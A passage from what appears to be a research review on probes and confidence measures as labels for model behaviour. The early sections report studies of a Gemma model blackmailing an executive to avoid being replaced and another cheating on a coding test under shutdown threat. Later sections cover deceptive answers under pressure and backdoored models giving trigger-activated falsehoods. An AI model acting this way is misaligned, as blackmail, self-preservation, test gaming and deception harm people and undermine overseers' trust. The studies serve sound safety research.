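A better label is the distribution of outcomes at each token, which researchers estimate by sampling many continuations from that point. Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from Llama's activations on ten maths questions, and a second probe to predict it from Gemma 2 2B's activations as it processed the same text. The losses were 0.11 and 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. The probe on Gemma therefore recovered most of the signal, even though Gemma was given only the text. The remaining gap may come from information present only in Llama's activations, but it may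 also arise because Gemma is the smaller model.

Computing this label takes around a million tokens or more for a single run, and small samples make it noisy. *Forking Fast* (2026) found that with enough samples, the distribution changes smoothly from token to token except for jumps at a few points.

Some probes predict a decision before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether two reasoning models would call a software tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 on both test sets. Their examples were different prompts, only some of which offered a suitable tool. A probe trained on such examples can learn which prompts lead to tool calls, but not which of two runs of the same prompt will.

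Even across prompts, probes may get most of their signal from the prompt's wording. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that used only the prompt text. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. The later gap shows that reasoning added information, but a fair test of the later probes would also give the classifier the text of the reasoning.

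### Blackmail and cheating in two Gemma models

An exploratory study of Gemma 3 12B labelled runs by outcome. The model played an AI assistant that learns it will be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs from the same prompt. The experimenter trained a probe on each of the 48 layers, using 83 hand-checked blackmail runs and a matched set in which the model held back.

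At the point where the model's written reasoning first mentioned its leverage, no probe performed better than chance after correction for the number of layers. By the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was about 0.74. The experimenter concluded that the decision forms during deliberation. That may be true, but by the end the texts differ and some may state the plan, so the probe could be detecting those differences. The study reports no classifier trained on the text alone for comparison. With about 180 examples, the early test could also have missed a weak signal.

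If the experimenter relabelled each position by the share of continuations that end in blackmail, the late signal would probably survive, but its interpretation as temptation might not. The "held back" label covers both runs that weighed blackmail and rejected it and runs that never weighed it, so the probe predicts an outcome rather than detecting temptation. Subtracting the probe's direction moved the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise for 15 to 20 runs per condition. A direction built from calm and desperate sentences moved the rate to 13% and 80%, but the experiment did not include a random direction of equal strength for comparison.

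A second small study gave Gemma-2-2B a coding task that it had supposedly failed seven times, with a threat of shutdown if the eighth attempt failed. The model could cheat by setting a variable that marked the solution as verified. It did so in 26% of 50 unsteered runs, in 44% when the experimenter steered it towards "calm and confident", and in 4% when the steering was reversed. In another scenario, where the shortcut was a file of stored answers, the model cheated in 46% of unsteered runs. Steering in either direction lowered that rate, to 8% and 0%, so the vector does not control a general strength of temptation.

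Other language models judged which runs counted as cheating. In a follow-up on the first scenario, two judges read the same unsteered runs, and one labelled 80% of them as cheating and the other 33%. The gap between 44% and 4% is well above the 15 points that the experimenter attributes to the choice of judge, so it would probably have the same direction with a new judge, although the absolute rates would change.

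In the same study, probes at the last prompt token predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when training and test runs came from the same 17 combinations of scenario and steering. When the experimenter held out a whole combination, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. The probes had largely learned to recognise the combination and how often the model cheats in it. That doesn't account for the full score, because perfect knowledge of the combination would give an AUROC of only about 0.75 at the published cheating rates. Something else must have differed between the runs or their labels.

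The experimenter then trained a direction on the model's replies, where it did separate cheating from honest runs, and subtracted it while the model wrote. Averaged over three conditions, cheating did not change according to one judge and fell by 9 points according to the other, mostly because of one condition. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. A readout of the activations predicted how undecided a model was between actions, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. A larger internal signal also does not mean a stronger effect on behavior. In *Under Pressure* (2026), urgent wording produced the largest signal in small models, but wording that presented visible success as the goal led to the most shortcuts.

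### Inclination estimated from choices

Studies of preference avoid some of these problems by combining many choices into one label. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum report, had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to 10,000 tasks with about 15 comparisons each. A linear probe then read the model's activations for each task presented alone. Its scores correlated with the utilities at 0.86 for new tasks and 0.82 for topics left out of training. A probe on text embeddings reached 0.35 on the left-out topics, so the subject of a task explains only part of the result.

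Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, extended the work with randomised option order and a stronger text baseline, which their probes also beat. They then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks below matched benign ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe's order reversed, but the text baseline still scored the harmful tasks lower. The finding that activations track choices has thus held for new tasks, new topics and altered preferences. Evidence that the direction controls choices is strong for Gemma, but the same method had no comparable effect on a larger Qwen model.

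A utility does not measure temptation. A task with strong attractions and strong drawbacks can get about the same utility as one the model is indifferent to. Because the labels come from choices, a task that attracts the model but that it always turns down gets a low utility. If the probe scored such a task highly, the usual evaluation would count that as an error.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences still appear when the label changes from its choices to the quality of its work. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked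 highly beat texts written for one it ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8%, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The fitted preferences therefore described what the models would choose but not what they would work for. An incentive test for conflict needs an incentive that has been shown to change the model's behaviour.

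Yuan and colleagues measured models' inclinations in moral dilemmas by the probabilities the models gave to the letters A and B. They randomised the order of the options and varied the cost of honesty, in the example from $1,000 to $100,000. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the cost rose. Reasoning made them more honest. That finding concerns what the models recommend, and it held across several model families, so it would probably also hold if the researchers sampled recommendations instead of using letter probabilities.

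Their explanation, that deception is an unstable state, is less secure. They base it partly on the finding that deceptive recommendations flipped more often than honest ones when they resampled the model. But unequal group sizes alone produce this pattern. Suppose that 80 of 100 first answers are honest and that resampling changes 8 of them to deceptive. Since the first and second samples are interchangeable, about 8 of the 20 deceptive answers should change to honest. The flip rate is then 10% for honest answers and about 40% for deceptive ones. Their test with noise added to the activations also compares flip rates between these two groups, so unequal group sizes could produce that result too.

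After reasoning, the models gave their recommendation a probability above 0.9, so a value such as 0.4 would be rare and the label would add little to the decision itself. Yuan and colleagues also forced an answer after each sentence of the reasoning. A run in which some forced answers are deceptive but the final answer is honest matches temptation more closely than a single probability does. But forced answers can mislead. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases where Qwen3-32B reasoned to the correct answer under pressure and then gave a wrong one. In 84% of them, the most probable letter just before the answer was still the correct one. The dilemmas also concern what the user should do, and a model that recommends honesty to a user might act differently when it bears the consequences itself.

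## How verbalized and logit confidence compare

Many widely deployed models do not reveal their token probabilities, so researchers studying them may have only verbalized confidence to use as a label. Verbalized and logit confidence track partly different properties, so whether the first can replace the second depends on what the label is for.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still have poor discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence is always 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If its confidence were 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 but its calibration would be poor. Calibration matters when the label uses a fixed cut-off such as 0.9, but discrimination matters more if the researcher can choose the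 cut-off after seeing the data.

The early comparisons mostly concerned calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that training on human feedback can distort a model's probabilities, but that adjusting a single temperature can largely correct them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained this way. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that verbalized confidence was still systematically overconfident when the prompt simply asked for it. Neither result shows which measure ranks answers better.

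A forecasting experiment shows that two confidence measures can discriminate equally well but differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis, where some of them work, had trained to forecast events from news articles. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the model's stated probability separated correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% only 44% of the time. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when forecasts are grouped by confidence, was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe.

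Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to forecasts with known outcomes but left the stated probabilities as they were, so the probe's better calibration doesn't show that it contained information missing from the stated probability. Replacing each stated probability with the accuracy observed at that level on earlier questions might close much of the gap and would barely affect the ranking. The output of a similar probe also shifted in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases when the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a false one.

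The probe and the stated probability did not discriminate equally well in every test. On questions from another news source, the stated probability's AUROC fell to 0.587. With GLM-4.5-Air, the probe reached 0.783 and the stated probability 0.691, and the probe still led by 0.11 after the researchers excluded reasoning that had already stated a probability. With the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead after a similar exclusion was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

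These forecasting results compare verbalized confidence with a probe, but the same study also tested token probabilities on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. Among the measures taken from the output, token probability over the whole response ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.865. But stated confidence, after recalibration, had the lowest calibration error.

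### Reports that cluster at the top

Verbalized confidence can also fail as a label because it hardly varies. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions and had it state its confidence as a percentage. The model was right 57% of the time, but 97.7% of its reports were near the top of the scale, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have labelled nearly every fact "known". The stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first token and 0.837 for the best of six probes on the model's activations.

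This ceiling effect is common in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but larger models show it too. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time, and its numbers had an AUROC of 0.50 on that test. The AUROC rose to 0.64 when the model chose from ten named classes, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Researchers should therefore check the distribution of reports before choosing a cut-off, and try a second format if the reports cluster.

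Fine-tuning can spread the reports out, but it may change the model under study. Cacioli trained Gemma to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The preregistered version used only questions on which the most common answer was right, so nearly all the training targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. An exploratory second version used all 2,000 training questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774, higher than entropy's. However, the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

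Hedging words are another form of verbalized confidence, and their meaning shifts between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, such as "I think", they averaged how often resampled answers agreed with the sentences containing it, then used that average to predict agreement for new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one.

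The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked more stable. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they excluded it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and fell for most other models too. The presence of a hedge is therefore probably a safer label than the specific hedge used.

### Correctness and commitment

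Even when verbalized confidence varies, it may vary with something other than correctness. Kumaran tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate call, reported how likely its answer was to be correct. These prompts did not mention abstaining. In the second, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. The prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

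Kumaran used the same questions to test how well each confidence measure predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model later abstained, then subtracted the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for abstention. A positive gap means the measure predicts abstention better than correctness.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each took two multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, giving eight model-test combinations. For logit confidence, Kumaran used the probability of the chosen option, rescaled with a temperature fitted on separate questions. The temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

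| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated log-probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.018 |
| Verbalized, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

The last row leaves out the combination in which nearly every number was 100. A neutral prompt without the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one test from 72% to 35%. The median gaps across models hardly changed.

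The gap is larger for verbalized confidence mainly because it predicts correctness poorly. Over the eight combinations, its median AUROC for abstention was 0.74 with the ten classes, compared with 0.72 for log-probabilities. For correctness, the medians were about 0.60 for verbalized confidence and 0.72 for log-probabilities. Verbalized confidence still added some information about the decision to abstain. When Kumaran combined the measures in one regression, the stronger of the two verbalized formats alone accounted for a median of 34% of the explained variation in abstention, compared with 11% for log-probabilities. For correctness, the verbalized measures alone typically accounted for about 2%.

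The second group of four models reasoned in writing before answering. It included Qwen 3 235B again, this time with reasoning turned on. Across four tests, the gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. But log-probabilities no longer had an advantage in predicting correctness. Verbalized confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where log-probabilities were available. On one test, Qwen's AUROC was 0.70 for verbalized confidence and 0.54 for log-probabilities.

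This is probably because the answer is nearly settled by the end of a long chain of reasoning, so the final token's probability is a poor indicator of earlier doubts. Logit confidence has therefore been shown to be better only for direct answers to multiple-choice questions, and it remains unclear which measure to use for reasoning models.

### A threshold on a noisy signal

Verbalized confidence can show a positive gap even if it measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for half of its answers and 60% for the rest, and these figures exactly match how often it is right. If it abstains whenever it states 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many answers stated at 60% are right and some stated at 80% are wrong. The gap is therefore 0.38, well above Kumaran's medians.

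Kumaran recognised this rival account, in which verbalized confidence is a noisy reading of a truth signal and the model abstains below some threshold. To test it, Kumaran used log-probability as a stand-in for the truth signal and subtracted from verbalized confidence the part that log-probability could predict. If the rival account is right, this residual should be only noise, which Kumaran expected to predict neither abstention nor correctness. With the ten-class reports, the residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. After the reverse subtraction, what remained of log-probability predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

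This rules out less than it seems to. If the report is v = t + e, where t is the truth signal and e is noise, and the model abstains when v falls below a threshold, then a high e both raises the report and makes the model less likely to abstain. The residual after subtracting t is e, so it predicts abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The residual would predict nothing only if the noise affected the report but not the decision.

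The analysis is therefore evidence against the view that verbalized confidence differs from log-probability only by random reporting error, and against the view that it contains much extra evidence about correctness. The analysis doesn't show whether the model has a separate readiness to commit or misjudges its own accuracy in a way that affects both the report and the decision. This distinction doesn't matter for choosing a label, because in both cases part of verbalized confidence correlates with what the model will do and is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

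Kumaran emphasizes the combinations where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, since extra truth evidence should have pushed it above. The subtraction itself can produce this reversal. If nearly all reports are identical, subtracting the part that rises with log-probability leaves residuals in the opposite order to log-probability. Where Gemma 4 almost always stated 100, the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would result from reversing log-probability's ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.80. The same effect lowers the residual's AUROC for abstention, so it cannot explain why abstention remained predictable.

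### Evidence from activations and steering

Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94. All the output measures together predicted this decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about it that the output measures lacked. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66, and its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the abstention probe. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results.

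Part of this contrast is expected, because the decision follows from the model's own processing, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Ashok and May's probes likewise predicted several of a model's behaviours but not whether its answers were wrong. Even so, a researcher who labelled facts by verbalized confidence and probed this position could get a high score from a probe that mostly detected readiness to commit.

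It is less certain when the signal forms. Kumaran concludes that it largely forms after the model has settled on an answer, because a probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68. But the model had not yet read the answer options at that point, so the increase to 0.94 could come from reading them.

For the steering test, Kumaran computed a vector from the average difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest verbalized confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then computed a second vector the same way for log-probability. Kumaran removed the first vector's component along the second and added the remainder to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering.

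The part of the log-probability vector that was separate from verbalized confidence also shifted abstention, so both directions affect the decision. This supports the idea that something specific to verbalized confidence plays a causal role, but a noisy estimate of correctness that guided the decision would have the same effect. The evidence comes from only one model, because the two vectors were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

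### Belief and commitment in deceptive answers

A single confidence report may mix an estimate of truth with a readiness to commit, so a researcher might ask about each separately. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of deception. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). Both ratings used ten classes. GPT-5-Nano, which did not see the ratings, then used the question, the written reasoning, the answer and the dataset's reference answer to judge whether the response was deceptive.

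Their main comparison used prompts that put the model under pressure but did not ask for a false answer. On DeceptionBench with the neutral prompt, responses from Qwen3-32B that the judge flagged as deceptive had an average belief of 0.35 and commitment of 0.56. For the other responses, belief was 0.81 and commitment 0.74. Low belief was the better detector of deception:

| Model and dataset | AUROC of low belief |
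|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.825 |

For Qwen, low commitment reached only 0.732 and 0.723. Low token likelihood was also weaker than low belief in all four comparisons. It did better for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, on DeceptionBench, but that result is based on 33 flagged responses. The paper also reports AUROCs of up to 0.99, but the data for these included prompts that required false answers, so the ratings may partly reflect which prompt was used.

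Token likelihood was a weak baseline. It averaged the probability of every token in the response, including the reasoning, so it largely measured how predictable the wording was. P(True) is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.856 for Qwen on MASK, close to the belief rating, but was weaker in the other three cases. Asad and colleagues measured P(True) in a fresh context without the written reasoning, but the belief rating came straight after that reasoning, which was also the judge's main evidence. A plan to mislead in the reasoning could therefore affect both the belief rating and the judge's decision.

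The low ratings don't depend entirely on this. When the same models rated the answers by themselves in a fresh context, average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest.

A bigger doubt is that low belief may indicate falsity as much as deception. The judge was normally supposed to count an answer that matched the reference as non-deceptive, so the flagged group should contain mostly false or unethical answers. A sharper test would compare deceptive answers only with honest mistakes. The labels are also uncertain. The judge agreed well with human annotators, but it agreed with three other language models on only 70% to 82% of responses.

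This success may differ from Kumaran's finding that verbalized confidence tracks correctness poorly because the models gave wrong answers for different reasons, even though both studies asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On a factual test, a model is usually wrong because it lacks the fact, so it has little basis for a low rating. A model that misleads under pressure often has the correct information in its prompt or reasoning. Stated belief could therefore be a useful label for some lies but a poor one for ignorance.

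The commitment rating was easier to change than the belief rating. On a set of ethical dilemmas, adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's average commitment in deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.1. Fine-tuning on about 22,000 unethical answers, none of which included a confidence rating, also raised commitment but barely changed belief. People who compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment, so commitment may be a reasonable label for how persuasive an answer is.

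Training can also make the belief rating unreliable. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, respectively. For the Qwen model, belief, commitment and token likelihood all distinguished false answers from correct ones at close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. These AUROCs don't measure how well the scores distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones.

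Asad and colleagues write that such models behave as though they believe the false answer. But the trigger was still in the prompt when the model rated its belief, so it may have distorted the rating as well as the answer. Either way, a high belief rating does not rule out that the model was trained to give a false answer.

### Which measure suits which property

| Property of interest | Better measure | Evidence | Caveat |
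|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a direct answer | Logit confidence | AUROC 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for ten-class reports (Kumaran) | Multiple-choice tests only |
| Correctness after written reasoning | Neither consistently | Verbalized confidence ranked answers better in 4 of 7 comparisons (Kumaran) | The final token's probability misses doubts within the reasoning |
| Correctness in a small model | Logit confidence | 0.701 for entropy, 0.554 for stated percentages (Cacioli) | One model with 4 billion parameters; another report format may do better |
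| The actual chance that an answer is right | Either, after recalibration on graded answers | Stated forecasts of 93% came true 70% of the time (Sarfati and colleagues) | Recalibration does little for ranking |
| Whether the model will stand by its answer | Verbalized confidence, by a small margin for direct answers | Median AUROC 0.74, against 0.72 for log-probabilities (Kumaran) | Readiness to commit is not knowledge |
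| Deception under pressure | Stated belief | 0.716 to 0.884, above token likelihood for two models (Asad and colleagues) | May detect falsity; can fail on trained-in falsehoods |

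## How a model produces its verbalized confidence

A researcher who labels examples by verbalized confidence because token probabilities are unavailable assumes that the two measure roughly the same thing. They would if the model derived its stated number from the probabilities of the answer it had just given. Neuroscientists call this a first-order account, in which the signal that drives a decision also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer and can use other evidence.

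### From the answer to the stated number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, traced the stated confidence through the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence classes and the word "Confidence:", and the model had to name a class without reasoning. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so any confidence signal at the line break after the answer would have formed before the model read the request for a rating.

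The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on the 25 questions with the highest ratings and on the 25 with the lowest. The model had answered all 50 correctly. Adding this vector at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline.

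The researchers next used patching. They hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class, and then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the token after it recovered none. They also copied the newline's activations from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the second question's rating, and copying in the other direction raised it, although the text of the questions stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations cause.

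To trace how confidence information reaches the rating, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that required a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking it from attending to the newline changed up to 21%, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the model gathers confidence information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the newline, and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

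The evidence for this cached-confidence account is good because several different interventions support it, and most of the results also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But the newline is not the only place the model stores confidence. With the original long prompt, preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the newline could attend to it. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing the newline's activations with an average had no effect, probably because the end of the written reasoning contained the same information.

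It is less certain that the model forms this signal while answering. The prompt first introduced a question "together with an answer you previously provided", which may itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments show that the model evaluates an answer when reading it back, before it is asked for a rating.

### What token probabilities leave unexplained

The position just before the answer offers the most direct test of a first-order account, because its last-layer vector produces the probabilities of the first answer token. Steering, patching and overwriting that position all left the stated confidence unchanged, which counts against a readout of first-token probability. But the probabilities of later tokens arise within the answer, and steering at the last answer token did change the stated confidence. The Magistral result also shows that overwriting one position can fail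 because the model has a copy of the information elsewhere.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found broader evidence using a regression. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained another 38%.

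The 10% is low, but 40% is a better benchmark than 100%, because even the confidence the model stated when it first answered explained only 40% of the variance in the later rating. The model gave that first confidence under a prompt that put the instructions before the question. All six summaries also cover only one wording of the answer, so they do not add up the probabilities of "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and they do not include P(True). The result is therefore strong evidence that stated confidence is not a readout of how probable the answer string was, but weaker evidence about other forms of logit confidence.

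The extra 38% does not have to concern correctness either. A model's stated confidence could be the sum of two parts, one that follows the log-probabilities and one that follows how often the topic came up in training. The newline's activations could then explain all the variance that log-probabilities miss, because they contain whatever the rating depends on. But if topic frequency adds no information beyond the log-probabilities about whether the answer is right, the activations would not improve predictions of correctness.

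On the trivia questions, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so its additional variance did not make it a better guide. Stated confidence might still add something when combined with log-probabilities, but this contribution was small in Kumaran's abstention study. The evidence therefore supports a separate computation, but not the stronger claim that this computation is a richer evaluation of answer quality.

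### Orthogonal directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar used one prompt that asked Qwen2.5-7B only to solve a problem and another that asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve it. From activations at the last token of each prompt, one linear probe predicted empirical accuracy over 50 samples with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.55, and another predicted the stated confidence with an R² of 0.85. The cosine between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but bases its stated confidence on a separate signal.

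A cosine this small is expected for almost any two vectors. *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) gives the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors in d dimensions as 1/√d. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and the cosine of a random pair would fall within 0.04 of zero about 98% of the time. The result rules out closely aligned weights, but the readouts could still be closely related.

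What matters is whether one probe's scores rise and fall with the other's. For weight vectors a and b and activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

corr = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The plain cosine leaves out Σ, so it treats all dimensions as if they varied equally. For example, if activations have three independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight vectors a = (1, 10, 0) and b = (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01. But their scores have a correlation of 0.99, because the large weights fall on dimensions that hardly vary and both scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension.

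Real activations have this uneven shape. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found fewer than 100 effective dimensions among the 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained truth probes on different kinds of statement and tested each probe on the other kinds. The covariance-weighted cosine in the formula above predicted how well the probes transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. They also extracted several mutually perpendicular directions from the same data, and each of the first five separated true from false statements well. Two perpendicular probes can therefore detect the same property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model represents a feature can also be almost perpendicular to a direction that reads it out.

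*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six properties in five models and mistakenly took average cosines below 0.06 as confirmation that the properties were structurally independent. In the same models, a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the average activation differences for the six properties.

Miao and Ungar recognised part of the problem, so they extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict confidence, this time from matched activations. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. The directions for one property explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other, and the strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. These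 results are much better evidence than the cosine, and they support the view that the two sets of directions are largely separate but overlap somewhat.

Even so, geometry may add little to what behaviour already shows. If a model's stated confidence hardly correlates with its accuracy, a probe that predicts confidence well and one that predicts accuracy well will have scores that hardly correlate, however the model encodes the two. The model here also gave its ratings before attempting an answer, whereas Gemma rated answers it could read, so a finding about one kind of rating may not hold for the other.

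### When one prompt asks for both

Miao and Ungar also compared contrast directions, which run from the average activation for low values to the average for high values. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the contrast directions for confidence and accuracy reached a cosine of +0.26, about fifteen times the typical value for random vectors, even though that model's probe weights looked perpendicular. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the model's judgement of its confidence.

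Their measurement does not fit that explanation well. The joint prompt told the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem, and the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must have come from the wording of the prompt, perhaps from the instruction to solve the problem afterwards. Whatever its cause, the effect is serious for a researcher who wants labels. Even when two prompts both ask for a number from 0 to 100, the difference between the "high confidence" and "low confidence" groups can point along the accuracy direction with one prompt and against it with the other.

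Steering shows that the confidence direction affects the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector raised the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45 to 86, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18. Miao and Ungar then chose the steering strength for each question to make the stated number match the accuracy probe's prediction, and expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037. This shows that the probe's estimates are good and that steering can control the output, but not that something in the model blocks accuracy information from reaching the stated number, since printing the probe's estimate would have a similar effect. The steering vector also came largely from prompts that told the model how confident to be, so it may partly encode compliance with those instructions.

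### Components that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make a model sound sure of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct answer. They measured the bias towards high ratings as the average logit of ratings such as 85 minus the average logit of ratings such as 15. They kept the cases in which the correct answer sharply reduced this bias, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two versions.

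Removing the 3,000 most important connections in the network, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the pull towards high numbers. The components with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and late layers, and for each model most of the top ten recurred across datasets. Steering the top ten reduced calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. A simple rescaling of Llama's stated numbers, fitted on graded answers, reached 0.008, so the drop in calibration error alone does not show that the steered model judges individual answers better.

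The most informative result comes from a control in which the researchers inserted other answers. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect".

| Inserted answer | Example | Average change in the pull towards high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
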